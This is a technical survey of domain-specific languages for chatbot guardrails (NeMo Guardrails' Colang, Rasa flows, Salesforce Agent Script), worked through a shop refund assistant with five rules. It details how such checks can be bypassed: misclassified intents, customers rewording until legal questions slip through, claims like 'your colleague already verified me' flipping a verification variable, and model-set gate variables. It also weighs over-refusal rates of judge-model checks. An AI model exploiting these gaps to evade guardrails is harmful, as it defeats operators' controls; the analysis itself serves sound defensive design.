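# Domain-Specific Languages for Programmable Dialogue Guardrails and Their Expressive Limits

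## What is a guardrail language, and what would it mean for one to be limited?

A guardrail is a check outside a language model that can block, change or redirect the model's input, its output, or the actions of an assistant built on it. A guardrail language is a small special-purpose language (a "domain-specific language") for writing such checks, which developers could also write in a general-purpose language such as Python. Developers mostly use a guardrail language when they offer a chat assistant to customers and want to settle parts of its behavior in advance, such as which topics it avoids or what has to happen before it can spend the company's money.

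### Where a guardrail sits

Training already gives a model some limits. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023), in *NeMo Guardrails*, call these embedded rails and contrast them with programmable rails, which a developer writes and can change without retraining the model. Their toolkit, made by NVIDIA, works as a proxy. The user's message goes first to the guardrail program, which calls the model, and the reply passes back through the program before reaching the user. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five places for a check: the user's message, retrieved documents, the course of the conversation, tool calls, and the finished reply. A tool is a function that the model can request the surrounding software to run, such as one that issues a refund.

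In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) sort ways of restraining a model by whether the control happens in training, in the prompt or the choice of words, in outside filters, in application frameworks like NVIDIA's, or at the point of action. Training, they argue, gives only statistical assurance. Mondl and Maisel (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, say the same of prompts and classifiers, and prefer a separate engine that tests each action against formal rules. Such an engine applies a rule the same way every time, even if the rule is bad. Rebedea and colleagues also advise against relying on their own toolkit alone.

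Without such a layer, a policy is only advice to the model. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which models serve simulated customers, the model receives the company's policy as a few pages of English. The airline policy includes a warning that the booking software does not check the cancellation rules. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues rewrote the enforceable part of these policies as formal rules and replayed 1,390 unguarded conversations by five fairly small models. In 28 conversations, about 2% of the total, at least 33 forbidden tool calls had gone through and changed the database. This is probably an undercount, since the replay could not check whether customers had consented.

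### From dialogue managers to guardrail scripts

Scripts that steer a conversation are older than large language models. *Rasa* (Bocklisch, Faulkner and colleagues, 2017) described an open-source toolkit typical of its decade. A classifier assigned each user message an intent, one label from a fixed list, and extracted the useful details. For "I need a taxi to the station", an example from *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024), it would produce the intent book_taxi and the destination "station". The destination filled a slot, a named blank in the assistant's form. A dialogue manager then picked the next action, such as asking for the pickup time, from a predefined list.

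In older, intent-based chatbots, the developer also wrote the replies, and *RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) uses this to distinguish them from generative chatbots. An intent-based chatbot cannot give legal advice unless somebody has written legal advice into it, but it can still do damage. Gatti and colleagues work with a chatbot for planning a factory floor, where a user might ask it to put a robot in a spot that another object already occupies. Chatbots could therefore make mistakes about order and data before language models were introduced.

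The fixed list of intents caused problems early on. When a refund form asks for an order number, a customer will type just the number, and Rasa's *It’s about time we get rid of intents* (2019) points out that labeling this reply with an intent adds nothing. Somebody who writes "I lost my wallet" may want to block a card or replace it. Rasa's *Breaking Free from Intents* (2023) gives the example of a bank customer who is told to visit the branch and replies "I have a broken leg", which a classifier would probably treat as medical and out of scope.

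A fixed list of intents also becomes inadequate when a model writes the replies. With scripted replies, developers could list everything the assistant might say and roughly anticipate what users would say back. With free-form replies, they can do neither. Rebedea and colleagues judge flow charts and state machines a poor fit for conversations this flexible. They kept the idea of a flow, a scripted sequence of conversation events with branches, but replaced the intent with a canonical form. This is a short standard phrase, such as "ask for legal advice", that a model produces to represent the meaning of a message. The developer supplies sample phrases, but the model can produce new ones. Flows and canonical forms are the main ingredients of Colang, their guardrail language.

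Rasa's later system divides the work in a similar way. A language model translates the conversation into a few commands (start the money-transfer flow, set the amount to 55), and deterministic code runs the flow. The commands cannot directly remove or rewrite flows already under way, so the 2024 paper concludes that a malicious user cannot override the business logic through prompt injection (text that covertly instructs the model). That seems right for the steps inside a flow, but the model still selects the flow and the amount. A legal-advice flow will not run if the model has labeled the message "ask about returns".

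### A refund assistant with five rules

Consider an online shop whose chat assistant can look up orders, verify a customer's identity, issue refunds and pass the conversation to a human. The shop wants it to obey five rules:

- Rule 1 (pattern): never show a full card number.
- Rule 2 (limit): no refund above $200 without a human.
- Rule 3 (order): verify identity before any refund.
- Rule 4 (data): refund only to the payment method found in the order lookup, and never more than was paid.
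- Rule 5 (meaning): give no legal advice.

A checker needs different information for each rule. Rule 1 requires only the text of a single reply. Rule 2 requires the amount in a tool call and some record that a person approved it. Rule 3 depends on what happened earlier, and Rule 4 on a comparison between the refund call and the data that a previous lookup returned. Rule 5 requires a judgment about meaning, because comparing numbers or strings can't determine whether "you could take this to small claims court" counts as legal advice. That judgment may also require more than one reply. Ramnauth and colleagues worry about assistants that drift into inappropriate advice over many turns, each of them acceptable when read alone.

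Real policies contain rules much like these. The retail policy in *τ²-Bench* requires the assistant to find the customer's account by email, or by name and zip code, even when the customer has already given the account ID. Refunds for returned goods must go to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file, which is slightly looser than Rule 4.

*LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a customer from that benchmark who received two tablets and wanted to return the more expensive one, for $989.70. The model looked up the account and the orders, then offered to send the refund to a Mastercard, and the customer explicitly confirmed. But the customer had paid with a gift card, so the policy didn't allow a refund to the Mastercard. Nobody was attacking the system, and the mistake was visible only in the order record. (In the refund assistant, the same request would also break Rule 2, because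 the amount is nearly five times the limit.) This mistake seems to be common, at least for smaller models. When Sankar and colleagues searched by computer for small corrections to blocked calls, 64 of the 88 they found redirected a refund to the original payment method.

### Traces, predicates and the code around them

An event is one recorded occurrence in a conversation, such as a user message, a reply, a tool call or a tool result. A trace is the ordered list of events so far. Suppose a customer asks for a refund, the assistant calls the order lookup, the lookup returns "$140, paid by Visa", and the assistant calls the refund tool to return $140 to that Visa. This four-event trace satisfies Rules 2 and 4 but breaks Rule 3, because no identity check precedes the refund. The 2017 Rasa toolkit already kept such a log and could rebuild a conversation's state by replaying it.

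A predicate is a test that returns true or false about an event or a value, such as "the refund amount is greater than 200". A runtime monitor is a program that watches the trace and allows or stops the next event according to a rule. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) formally defines a monitor as a function that takes a finite trace and returns a verdict. Gatti and colleagues' monitors receive one event at a time and return true, false or inconclusive. For Rule 3, the verdict stays inconclusive while the trace contains neither an identity check nor a refund. A successful check makes it true whatever follows, provided one conversation serves one customer. A refund with no check before it makes the verdict permanently false, so the monitor has to act before the refund tool runs.

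Every rule divides the possible traces into allowed and forbidden ones. A language's expressiveness is the range of such divisions it can define. A language whose predicates apply only to the current tool call cannot express Rule 3, because "verify, then refund" and "refund, then verify" contain exactly the same refund call, so no script can permit one and block the other. Developers can easily work around this by keeping a variable called identity_verified in the application and passing it along with every call. The script then requires identity_verified to be true, but the code that sets the variable is in another file.

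Code in that position is called host code. It is general-purpose code, usually Python, that a guardrail script calls to do what the script cannot. For Rule 5, the script usually relies on a judge model, which is a language model or classifier that decides whether a text breaks a rule. Rebedea and colleagues check replies by prompting a model to answer yes or no to whether the text is legal, ethical and harmless.

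A limited guardrail language is one whose designers left out some features, which may include loops, memory of earlier events, or the ability to call other programs. They usually do this to support static analysis, which means working out what a script can do without running it. For example, an analyst might want to establish that no path through the refund script calls the refund tool for more than $200 without human approval.

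Whether a tool can answer such questions reliably depends on the language. A question is decidable if some procedure always answers it correctly in finite time. For example, it is decidable whether two lists of dollar limits permit the same refunds, but it is undecidable whether an arbitrary Python function will ever return True, so no tool can answer that question correctly for every function.

### Three senses of "auditable"

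Calling a guardrail script auditable can mean that a reviewer, perhaps a lawyer or a compliance officer, can read the rules and understand what they require. Some evidence that rules can be readable in this sense comes from policy-as-code, the practice of keeping access and compliance rules in versioned, testable files that a separate engine evaluates. *Cedar* (2024), which introduces a language of this type from Amazon Web Services, rates its policies as at least as readable as those of two competitors, but acknowledges that the rating is subjective. Brevity also helps. Sankar and colleagues fit their retail policy into 17 rules and 97 lines, but they wrote it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs that few compliance officers know.

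Auditable can also mean analyzable, in that a tool can prove facts about the rules that hold in every case. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes a translator that turns policies into formulas for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of constraints. The encoding is decidable, and a developer can use it to confirm that a rewritten set of policies grants exactly the same permissions as the old one, which testing on examples could not establish.

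Or it can mean traceable, so that someone reading the log can tell which rule produced a decision. Each denial in Sankar and colleagues' system includes the names of the rules that failed, such as retail.confirmation when the customer has not agreed to a change. Replaying their logs reproduced all 7,720 decisions from the live runs.

A system can have one of these properties and lack the others. A Python check can write an excellent log but be impossible to analyze in general. A log can show that a judge model refused under Rule 5 without explaining why this particular sentence counted as legal advice. The line about identity_verified is readable, and a tool could prove that no refund goes out while the variable is false, but the proof would not cover the code that sets the variable to true.

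### Two views of the limits

One view is that limiting a language makes its rules checkable. In the best-known statement of this view, *The Rule of Least Power*, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006) recommend using the least powerful language that suits the purpose on the web. They rank languages from plain descriptions such as HTML, through access control lists, to Turing-complete languages such as Java and C, which can compute anything a computer can. One typically has to run a program in a Turing-complete language to learn what it does. They also write that weaker languages are usually easier to secure and that their remaining security problems are easier to find. Cedar's designers reasoned similarly when they kept the language small enough to translate completely into logic.

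The opposing view is that limits push the real decisions into host code. An early version appeared while the web rule was still a draft, when Nicol (2005), on a mailing list of the web's standards body, quoted the programmer Bill de hÓra, who found it "so very common" for deliberately weak languages to have power added later. Nicol disagreed, at least for the web, arguing that other programs can't process data wrapped in too much code. In their final text, Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn concede part of the point, warning that clumsy workarounds for a language that is too limited create complexity of their own.

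Guardrail toolkits openly offer such patches. NVIDIA tells developers to write custom actions in Python "for complex logic and external integrations". In one of Rebedea and colleagues' sample scripts, a flow calls a function named check_jailbreak, stores the result as "allowed", and blocks the message if the result is false. A reviewer can read that flow in seconds, but a Python function and a prompt determine what counts as a jailbreak (an attempt to talk the model out of its limits). Problems can hide in that code. Their paper says the companion function for checking replies returns True when a reply breaks the rule, but the printed code returns False in that case. The code also looks for the letters "no" anywhere in the judge model's answer, so "yes, nothing harmful here" would count as a no.

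Defenders of restricted languages can reply that the boundary is still useful because it leaves a short list of outside facts to check by other means. Sankar and colleagues, for example, state that their proofs assume the code reporting the state of the database is faithful, and do not cover the step that turns a customer's free-form "sure, go ahead" into a record of consent. How much this helps depends on how much of each rule the script itself can express. For Rule 2, the script can at least include the $200 comparison, and the only outside fact it needs is whether a human approved. For Rule 5, it may include little more than the name of the judge model.

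## How does Colang turn a dialogue script into a guardrail?

A Colang script is a set of patterns, each pairing something a customer might mean with what the assistant should do next. A Python program called the runtime compares these patterns with the ongoing conversation. It uses a language model to infer what the customer means, so most patterns depend on a guess that the script doesn't control. The mechanism is simplest in Colang 1.0, the older of the language's two versions.

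### A script for Rule 5

A 1.0 script has three main kinds of block, which NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax* describes. A "user" block lists example messages under a canonical form, a "bot" block does the same for the assistant's replies, and a "flow" block puts the two in order. The shop could write Rule 5 (no legal advice) like this:

```text
define user ask for legal advice
  "Can I sue you over a broken phone?"
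  "Is your return policy even legal?"
  "What are my rights if you refuse?"
```

define bot refuse legal advice
  "I can't give legal advice, but I can explain our return policy."

define flow legal advice
  user ask for legal advice
  bot refuse legal advice
```

The plain-English labels come from *Prompt Learning for Domain Adaptation in Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2022) by Makesh Sreedhar and Christopher Parisien, who later worked on the NVIDIA toolkit. They replaced terse intent labels such as check_balance with phrases like "check balance in bank account". They argue that models have trouble applying terse labels to unfamiliar subjects, and that long descriptions can lead them to hallucinate.

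Suppose a customer writes, "Your blender scorched my counter. Could I take you to small claims court?" To name the intent, the runtime first finds the five example messages closest in meaning. It puts them into a prompt with general instructions, a sample conversation and the current conversation, and the model writes a canonical form for the latest message. Rebedea and colleagues set the model's temperature to zero for this step so that it gives its most probable answer. Ideally, that answer is "ask for legal advice", even though none of the examples mentions small claims.

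Next, the runtime uses ordinary code to look for a flow that this canonical form would start or continue. It finds the legal advice flow, whose next line is "bot refuse legal advice". The script contains the exact wording of the refusal, so the model doesn't have to generate it, and the customer receives the shop's own sentence after a single model call.

A message that matches no flow takes three calls to the model: one to name the intent, one to choose the next step and one to write the answer. In the logs in NVIDIA's *Core Colang Concepts*, "What is the capital of France?" had no flow, so it took all three calls and 1.79 seconds in total, with "bot response for general question" as the next step. A greeting with a scripted answer took one call and 0.48 seconds.

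If the shop deleted the quoted sentence from its bot block, the flow would still work, but the model would write the refusal itself, guided only by the phrase "refuse legal advice". It would probably do this well most of the time, but nothing in the script would stop it from adding that small claims courts are cheap and that customers rarely need a lawyer there.

Another problem is that Rule 5 restricts what the assistant says, while the flow reacts to what the customer asks. If a customer asks how long they have to return a toaster, the assistant may add a claim about consumer law without triggering the legal advice flow. To cover this case, the shop needs to check replies. Colang 1.0 lets a flow begin with `bot ...`, which matches every reply whatever its canonical form, and then call a judge model. This check doesn't depend on recognizing the customer's request, but the judge model still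 has to recognize legal advice.

### A flow for Rule 3

Flows are a more natural fit for rules about order. Rule 3 requires an identity check before any refund, and the shop could adapt an authentication example from NVIDIA's syntax guide:

```text
define subflow verify identity
  if not $identity_verified
    bot ask for email and zip code
    user give account details
    $identity_verified = execute verify_customer

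define flow refund
  user ask for refund
  do verify identity
  if $identity_verified
    $receipt = execute issue_refund
    bot confirm refund
  else
    bot refuse refund
```

A subflow is reusable and runs only when another flow calls it with `do`. The dollar sign marks a variable, and `execute` runs an action, which is host code that the application supplies. When a customer asks for a refund, the runtime enters the refund flow and, because `$identity_verified` is not yet true, asks for an email address and zip code. The flow can continue only after a message that the model labels "give account details". If the customer instead replies "why do you need that?", the refund doesn't go ahead.

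Ramnauth and colleagues write that frameworks like this one typically enforce local constraints on inputs and outputs, not rules over long sequences of events. The refund flow is at least a partial exception, since it enforces a sequence of steps across several turns, but only on its own path. If another developer adds a flow for canceled orders that executes `issue_refund` without first calling the subflow, the shop will break Rule 3 even though the refund flow is still correct. And since all variables in Colang 1.0 are global, any flow can set `$identity_verified` to true. To rule that out, a reviewer has to read every flow as well as the host code.

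### When the model picks the wrong label

Suppose, for illustration, that the model recognizes 95% of legal questions. Out of 1,000 such questions, 950 get the scripted refusal and the other 50 bypass the flow. Some of those 50 get a label that belongs to another flow, such as "ask about returns", and the runtime follows that flow. Others get a label that no flow uses, such as "ask about compensation", and the model chooses the next step.

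Rebedea and colleagues present this fallback as a strength. If a travel assistant has a flow for booking bus tickets and a user wants a flight, the model should generate a similar sequence. It may likewise generate a refusal for an unrecognized legal question, or its own training may lead it to decline. If it declined 30 of the 50, only 20 customers would get legal advice, which would be a good outcome but a result of the model's behavior rather than the shop's script.

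The missed 5% are also likely to be oddly worded questions rather than a random sample, and a persistent customer can keep rewording. If errors were independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts slips past the flow would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Errors on rewordings of one question are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be lower, but somebody who finds a wording that works can reuse it.

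The effect of a missed label depends on the rule. If the refund flow is the only route to the refund tool, a customer whose request goes unrecognized doesn't get a refund, which is annoying but doesn't break Rule 3. The same error can break Rule 5, because the assistant can give legal advice without a tool. Developers can therefore rely more safely on flows that grant access to something than on flows that are meant to intercept something.

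In their 2023 paper, Rebedea and colleagues turned a banking dataset with 77 intents into a Colang application and tested it on 231 messages, three for each intent. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced the right canonical form for 77% of the messages. This fell to 65% when the application had only three example messages per intent, and to 50% when it had one. A newer model, gpt-3.5-turbo, scored only 38%, mainly because it tended to write variations on the expected phrase. The model's score rose to 73% when the runtime accepted any phrase close enough in meaning.

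The NeMo Guardrails paper concludes that flows can guide conversations, even with small open models. That seems generous for a safety rule, though less so for answering routine banking questions. Some wrong labels did no harm, since text-davinci-003 chose the right next step in 83% of cases, more often than it labeled the user's message correctly. The models tested are now very old, and choosing among 77 similar banking requests is harder than recognizing a legal question. A shop using a current model should expect much better recognition, but it would have to measure the rate on its own customers' messages.

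The shop can also change how it handles messages that the model doesn't recognize. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* describes an option to label messages purely by their similarity to the examples, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) with no call to the language model. NVIDIA's *nemo_microservices.types.shared.user_messages_config* adds a similarity threshold and a fallback intent for anything below it. The shop could give that fallback intent a flow with a fixed reply, such as "I can only help with orders and refunds." Unfamiliar legal questions would then get a harmless answer. But the assistant would become about as rigid as the intent-based chatbots that Colang was meant to improve on, and a legal question that resembled an example about returns would still get through.

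### What the safety checks achieved in 2023, and what they cost

The paper's best-known numbers come from yes-or-no questions put to a judge model, and they provide little evidence about flows. Rebedea and colleagues used 100 prompts that were especially effective at drawing bad answers from language models, plus 100 ordinary requests. One check used the judge model to decide whether the user's message would make a model misbehave, and another used it to decide whether the reply was acceptable.

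| Model | Harmful prompts blocked without guardrails | Harmful prompts blocked with both checks | Helpful prompts blocked with both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 24% | 97% | 5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 93% | about 99% | 2% |

Without guardrails, neither model refused any harmless requests. The checks made a very large difference to the model with weak safety training. They changed the other model's results only slightly, blocking about six more harmful prompts and two harmless requests.

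Whether that is a good trade depends on the customers. If one message in 1,000 to the shop were harmful, a 2% error rate would mean refusing about 20 innocent customers for each harmful message. Most of those harmful messages would have failed anyway, because gpt-3.5-turbo already blocked 93% by itself. On these figures, the checks would turn away more than 300 innocent customers for every additional harmful message they stopped. (The 2% comes from only two prompts, so the true rate could easily be several times lower or higher.)

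Two other checks in the toolkit target false statements. In the first, the judge model decides whether a reply follows from a given text, and both OpenAI models were right about 80% of the time. The second samples several answers to the same question and checks whether they disagree, on the theory that invented facts vary between attempts. Rebedea and colleagues tested the second check on 20 questions with false premises, such as when the undersea city in the Gulf of Mexico was established. The number of questions that gpt-3.5-turbo declined or flagged as doubtful rose from 13 (65%) to 19 (95%).

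Making three model calls in a row roughly tripled latency and cost compared with asking the model directly for a reply. Each call needed the previous result, so the runtime couldn't make them at the same time. NVIDIA later added an option, off by default, to predict the canonical form, next step and reply in a single call. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, the runtime still uses the next step from a matching flow if there is one.

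### Colang 2.0: one stream of events

Colang 2.0 is a complete redesign. Version 1.0 gave user and bot messages their own special syntax, whereas 2.0 builds everything from events, actions and flows. NVIDIA's *Event Generation & Matching* describes a common channel that carries every relevant event, including user messages, replies and the results of actions. Flows read the channel with `match` and publish to it with `send`. In these terms, Rule 3 might look like this:

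```text
flow main
  activate refund after identity check

flow refund after identity check
  match IdentityChecked(success=True)
  match RefundRequested() as $request
  send StartRefund(amount=$request.amount)
```

The runtime processes these lines in order and waits at each `match` line until a matching event arrives. If a RefundRequested event for $140 comes first, nothing happens, because the flow is still at its first line. After a successful identity check, the flow moves to the second line, and when the next refund request arrives, it sends StartRefund with the requested amount. A developer could add the $200 limit from Rule 2 by putting an `if` before the last line.

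An event matches if it has the name and parameter values written in the script. The runtime ignores any parameters the script leaves out. If the developer had written `match IdentityChecked()`, a failed check would also have matched, and a customer who had just failed verification could have received a refund. A reviewer could easily miss this error because the shorter line looks reasonable.

A `match` line also can't undo an event that has already happened. The refund flow works as a barrier only if the payment code issues refunds solely in response to StartRefund. Rule 1 (never show a full card number) faces the same limit. Colang 2.0 can match text against regular expressions, which describe patterns such as sixteen digits in a row, but by the time a finished reply appears on the channel, the customer may have read it. The check has to come earlier, and it could go in the standard flow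 `bot say`, which outputs the assistant's lines. NVIDIA's *More on Flows* shows how to replace this flow with a version that logs the text first. A developer could test for card numbers at the same point, provided every reply goes through that flow.

### Starting flows and settling conflicts

In Colang 1.0, every flow is active from the beginning. In 2.0, the runtime begins with a flow called `main`, and other flows run only if something launches them. `start` launches a flow and moves on, `await` launches it and waits for it to finish, and `activate` restarts it each time it ends. A safety flow therefore has no effect if the developer forgets to activate it. Variables are local unless the script declares them global, so a reviewer has fewer places to search for code that can change `$identity_verified`.

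In the refund script, the flow restarts from the top after each refund, so the customer has to pass a new identity check before the next one. This is stricter than Rule 3. If the shop wanted one check to cover several refunds, it could put the last two lines inside a loop. A flow stops when the flow that started it ends, so a safety check started inside a short greeting flow stops when the greeting ends.

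An activated flow can also miss messages. In one of NVIDIA's examples, an activated flow answers "Hi" with "Hello again" and then waits for "Bye". If the user says "Hi" a second time, nothing happens, because the flow has moved past that line and won't restart until it ends. Similarly, a legal advice flow that refuses, offers to pass the conversation to a human, and waits for a yes or no would miss a second legal question. NVIDIA's remedy is a label, `start_new_flow_instance`, which starts a new copy of the flow before the first one ends.

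Many flows can follow the same conversation in parallel, which Colang 1.0 does not allow. If two of them match an event and call for the same action, the runtime performs it once and both continue. If they call for different actions, the runtime performs the action from the flow with the more specific match, and the other flow fails. It calculates specificity by starting at 1 and multiplying by 0.9 for each event parameter that the script leaves out. A line that specifies two of an event's five parameters gets a score of 0.9³, or 0.729. If the scores are equal, the runtime chooses at random, according to NVIDIA's *Defining Flows*.

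That is a reasonable way to make an animated character behave naturally, one of NVIDIA's intended uses, but it is less suitable for safety rules. A flow that refuses legal questions and a flow that tries to help with everything could end up with equal scores, and the customer would get legal advice half the time. Developers can set a priority between 0 and 1 that multiplies a flow's score, but this can only lower the score. To make sure the refusal wins, they would have to lower the priority of every flow that might compete with it. They can also put flows into separate "interaction loops", where different actions don't conflict, but then both flows act, and the customer could receive both the refusal and the advice.

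### Letting a model fill in the script

Colang 2.0 does not need a language model for its basic operation. Developers have to turn the model on, whereas in 1.0 it became involved as soon as a script defined a user intent. NVIDIA's *What's Changed* gives the command as `activate llm continuation`. The model then handles messages that no flow covers, much as it does in 1.0. Because the fallback now requires this line, a reviewer can look for it in the script. Many developers will want the fallback, because an assistant without it may not respond to an unexpected message. In the *CoDial* system (2025), a model writes Colang scripts that turn on a fallback of this kind.

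The guardrail also still depends on recognizing the user's intent. A message that exactly matches an example in a script goes straight to its flow without a model call. According to NVIDIA's documentation, examples "will never cover all the cases", and the model tries to match other messages with an intent. In a sample script in NVIDIA's *LLM Flows*, a flow refuses political questions based on one example, "who is the best president". It also catches "what party should I vote for", while the model answers a request for a joke, as it should. If the model had matched the question about parties with a different intent, it would have answered that too.

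A new operator, written `...`, lets the model supply part of the script during the conversation. (In 1.0, the three dots in `user ...` stood for any message instead.) A developer can write an instruction after the dots, and the model's answer becomes the value of a variable. NVIDIA's *Make use of Large Language Models (LLM)* uses this to extract the user's name from the conversation, with "friend" as the answer if the user hasn't given one. The same page warns that developers have no explicit control over the answer's format and that "sometimes it will fail to generate the expected result". It recommends writing precise instructions and checking the type of the returned value.

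Checking the type would not help with a line like this one:

```text
$identity_verified = ..."Has the customer proved who they are? Answer True or False."
```

A script could use this variable the same way as the one in the refund flow above. But if a customer writes "your colleague already verified me", the variable might well be set to True, which would be a correctly formatted value based on a wrong judgment.

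The operator can also produce an entire flow. One of NVIDIA's examples consists mainly of an English instruction to talk about cars and politely decline everything else, followed by three dots. This is effectively a prompt inside a Colang file. It is easy to read, but the model may interpret it differently in different conversations, and the script contains no separate steps to check.

### Documented limits and current status

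NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* lists the weaknesses of version 1.0. The language is mainly for text, offers little support for natural-language instructions, and can't run several actions or flows at once, so a script has to run multiple checks on the user's message one at a time. The runtime has no explicit object for the conversation's state, and it slows down as events accumulate, which is a problem for guardrails in long conversations.

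The "absence of a formal language description" is the most important item for anyone who wants to prove something about a script. No document defines precisely what every valid 1.0 script means, so doubtful cases can only be settled by what the runtime does. Anyone building a static analysis tool would first have to reconstruct the language's definition, and any proof would hold only if that reconstruction was right. NVIDIA's list of improvements in 2.0 doesn't include a formal description either, though 2.0 has a fairly detailed reference manual in ordinary prose, which explicitly covers some awkward matters, such as the random choice between equal matches.

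Colang files can also be dangerous because they can call Python functions and make repeated model calls. NVIDIA therefore tells developers not to load files from untrusted sources without inspecting them carefully.

Colang 2.0 has been slow to replace 1.0. When it entered beta in 2024, NVIDIA expected it to become the default in release 0.11.0 of the toolkit, according to the announcement reproduced in NewReleases' *NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.9.0*. By late 2026 the toolkit had reached release 0.24.1, but the documentation still described 2.0 as a beta and 1.0 as the default. The documentation also states that NVIDIA's library of ready-made guardrails is not yet fully usable from 2.0. Much of the recent work listed in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* has gone into a separate engine that runs many of the built-in checks without Colang. Developers who choose Colang today must therefore choose between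 1.0, which has no formal definition, and 2.0, which is more capable but has been in beta for about two years.

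## What other languages are used to script what an assistant says and does?

Several languages are related to Colang, and they differ mainly in what a script describes. A script in a flow language describes the steps of a task, one in a rule language describes situations that call for intervention, and one in an output language describes the text that a model may produce. The shop could use all three kinds at once, since Rule 3 is about steps, Rule 2 is about a single refund call, and Rule 1 is about text.

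### Rasa flows

Developers write flows for CALM, Rasa's system for assistants built on language models, in YAML, a text format for nested lists and settings. A refund flow for Rules 2 and 3 might look like this:

```text
refund:
  description: refund an order
  steps:
    - call: verify_identity
      next:
        - if: not slots.identity_verified
          then:
            - action: utter_cannot_refund
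              next: END
        - else: ask_amount
    - id: ask_amount
      collect: refund_amount
      next:
        - if: slots.refund_amount > 200
          then:
            - link: pattern_human_handoff
        - else: pay
    - id: pay
      action: issue_refund
      next: END
```

A `collect` step prompts the customer for a value and waits for it. An `action` step runs host code or sends a prepared reply. A `call` step runs another flow and then returns. A `link` step ends the current flow and starts a different one, here the built-in handover to a human.

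Unlike a Colang flow, this flow contains no customer messages. The model outputs only commands, and Bocklisch and colleagues allow seven in their 2024 paper: start a flow, cancel a flow, set a slot, make small talk, answer from a knowledge base, hand over to a human, and ask which of several flows the customer meant. Because the model's input includes the conversation so far and the flow descriptions, it can interpret replies that an intent classifier could not. If the assistant asks whether the customer is flying economy and the customer types "sadly", the model sets the economy slot to true.

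According to Rasa's *Flow Policy*, the engine that runs the steps is a state machine that keeps active flows on a stack, so the flow that started last finishes first. If a customer asks about a delivery in the middle of a refund, the assistant answers and then resumes the refund where it stopped.

This division of labor suits Rule 2. If the model misreads $1,500 as $150, the customer gets too little money, but the refund stays within the shop's $200 limit, as long as `issue_refund` pays the amount in the slot that the script has just checked.

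Rule 3 depends on what Rasa does when a called flow ends, which a reviewer could easily miss. According to Rasa's documentation of flow steps, when a called flow reaches `END`, control returns to the calling flow, which continues with its next step. So if a customer fails the identity check and `verify_identity` ends there, the refund flow carries on. The script above therefore tests `identity_verified` right after the call.

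By default, the engine also skips a `collect` step if its slot already has a value, so an early "yes, I confirm" might count as consent to an amount nobody has mentioned yet. Developers can add `ask_before_filling: true` to make the assistant ask anyway.

Slots are the main memory in this language. When a flow ends, the engine by default clears the slots that the flow collected, though developers can list some to keep. A `collect` step can reject a value and ask again, but its condition may refer only to the slot it is collecting. It can compare the refund with $200, but it can't compare the refund with the price in the order record, which is the check Rule 4 requires. Rasa directs developers to use host code for more complex checks.

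Prepared replies keep legal advice out of the flows themselves, but a model can still write text in two places. It can rephrase prepared replies through an optional component, which Bocklisch and colleagues warn may change their meaning, and it may write the answers drawn from the knowledge base. The shop would need separate checks for Rule 5 in both.

Bocklisch and colleagues tested their system on an assistant for a travel rewards account, using 71 conversations of up to 19 turns. With GPT-4 producing the commands, it passed 68, compared with 34 for an intent-based version that took similar effort to build. They had used these conversations to guide them while building both versions. The conversations varied what customers did, such as correcting an amount, rather than how they phrased it, so the result is weak evidence of how well either version handles unusual wording.

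Rasa has since given the model more freedom. Goerz (2025), in *Behind the Release Notes*, announced a beta version of autonomous steps, in which a flow hands control to a sub-agent, a model that chooses its own tools until it finishes or a stated condition holds. The sub-agent automatically gets tools for setting the slots in its exit condition, so if a developer made `identity_verified` the exit condition, the model could mark the customer as verified.

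### Agent Script

Salesforce started with a model in charge and then added fixed steps. In the earlier version of Agentforce, its product for building assistants, a model made every decision, and even a simple exchange took at least three model calls. Agent Script lets developers take some of those decisions back. Its unit is the subagent (a "topic" until April 2026), which covers one area of conversation and has its own instructions and tools. Leaving out the definition of the refund action, a subagent for the shop might look like this:

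```text
subagent refunds:
   description: "Handle refund requests"
   reasoning:
      instructions: ->
         | Help the customer with the refund.
         if @variables.refund_amount > 200:
            | Explain that a colleague has to approve it.
      actions:
         pay: @actions.issue_refund
            available when @variables.identity_verified and @variables.refund_amount <= 200
            with amount=@variables.refund_amount
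         hand_over: @utils.escalate
            description: "Pass the conversation to a person"
```

An arrow introduces logic, which runs as code, and a vertical bar introduces text for the model. The engine processes the instructions from top to bottom and builds a prompt from the text whose conditions are met. The model receives both sentences for a $300 refund but only the first for a $140 refund.

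The most important line for safety is `available when`. While its condition is false, the platform removes the tool from the list the model receives, so nothing a customer writes can make the model call it. By contrast, the model may fail to follow anything after a vertical bar.

The sample order assistant in *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* (Shrivastava, 2026) combines text instructions with coded conditions. A text instruction tells the model to verify customers before sharing order details, but only the `available when` condition is binding, and it prevents the model from using the order subagent until the customer is verified. The sample leaves the choice of subagent partly to the model, which is instructed to make its best guess if the request is unclear.

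The gate is reliable only if the variables it checks are. Salesforce's guide for architects warns developers never to let the model set a gate variable, although the language has a tool, `@utils.setVariables`, that allows this. If the developer changed the line that passes the amount to `with amount=...`, the three dots would make the model take the amount from the conversation. The gate would then check one amount while the tool paid another.

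The platform does not hide a tool after the model has used it, so the model may call it again. In the script above, nothing changes after a refund, so the assistant could pay the customer twice. To prevent this, the refund action could set a variable such as `refund_done`, which the gate would also check.

Two optional blocks, `before_reasoning` and `after_reasoning`, run fixed code before and after the model's turn. `before_reasoning` runs again after every tool call, so a refund issued there could go out more than once. Salesforce recommends treating `after_reasoning` as the guardrail layer. That seems like poor advice for rules about text, because the block runs after the model has responded. It also doesn't run if the model shows the customer the output of an action that the developer has marked as displayable. Salesforce documents this and suggests moving essential logic to the start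 of the next subagent.

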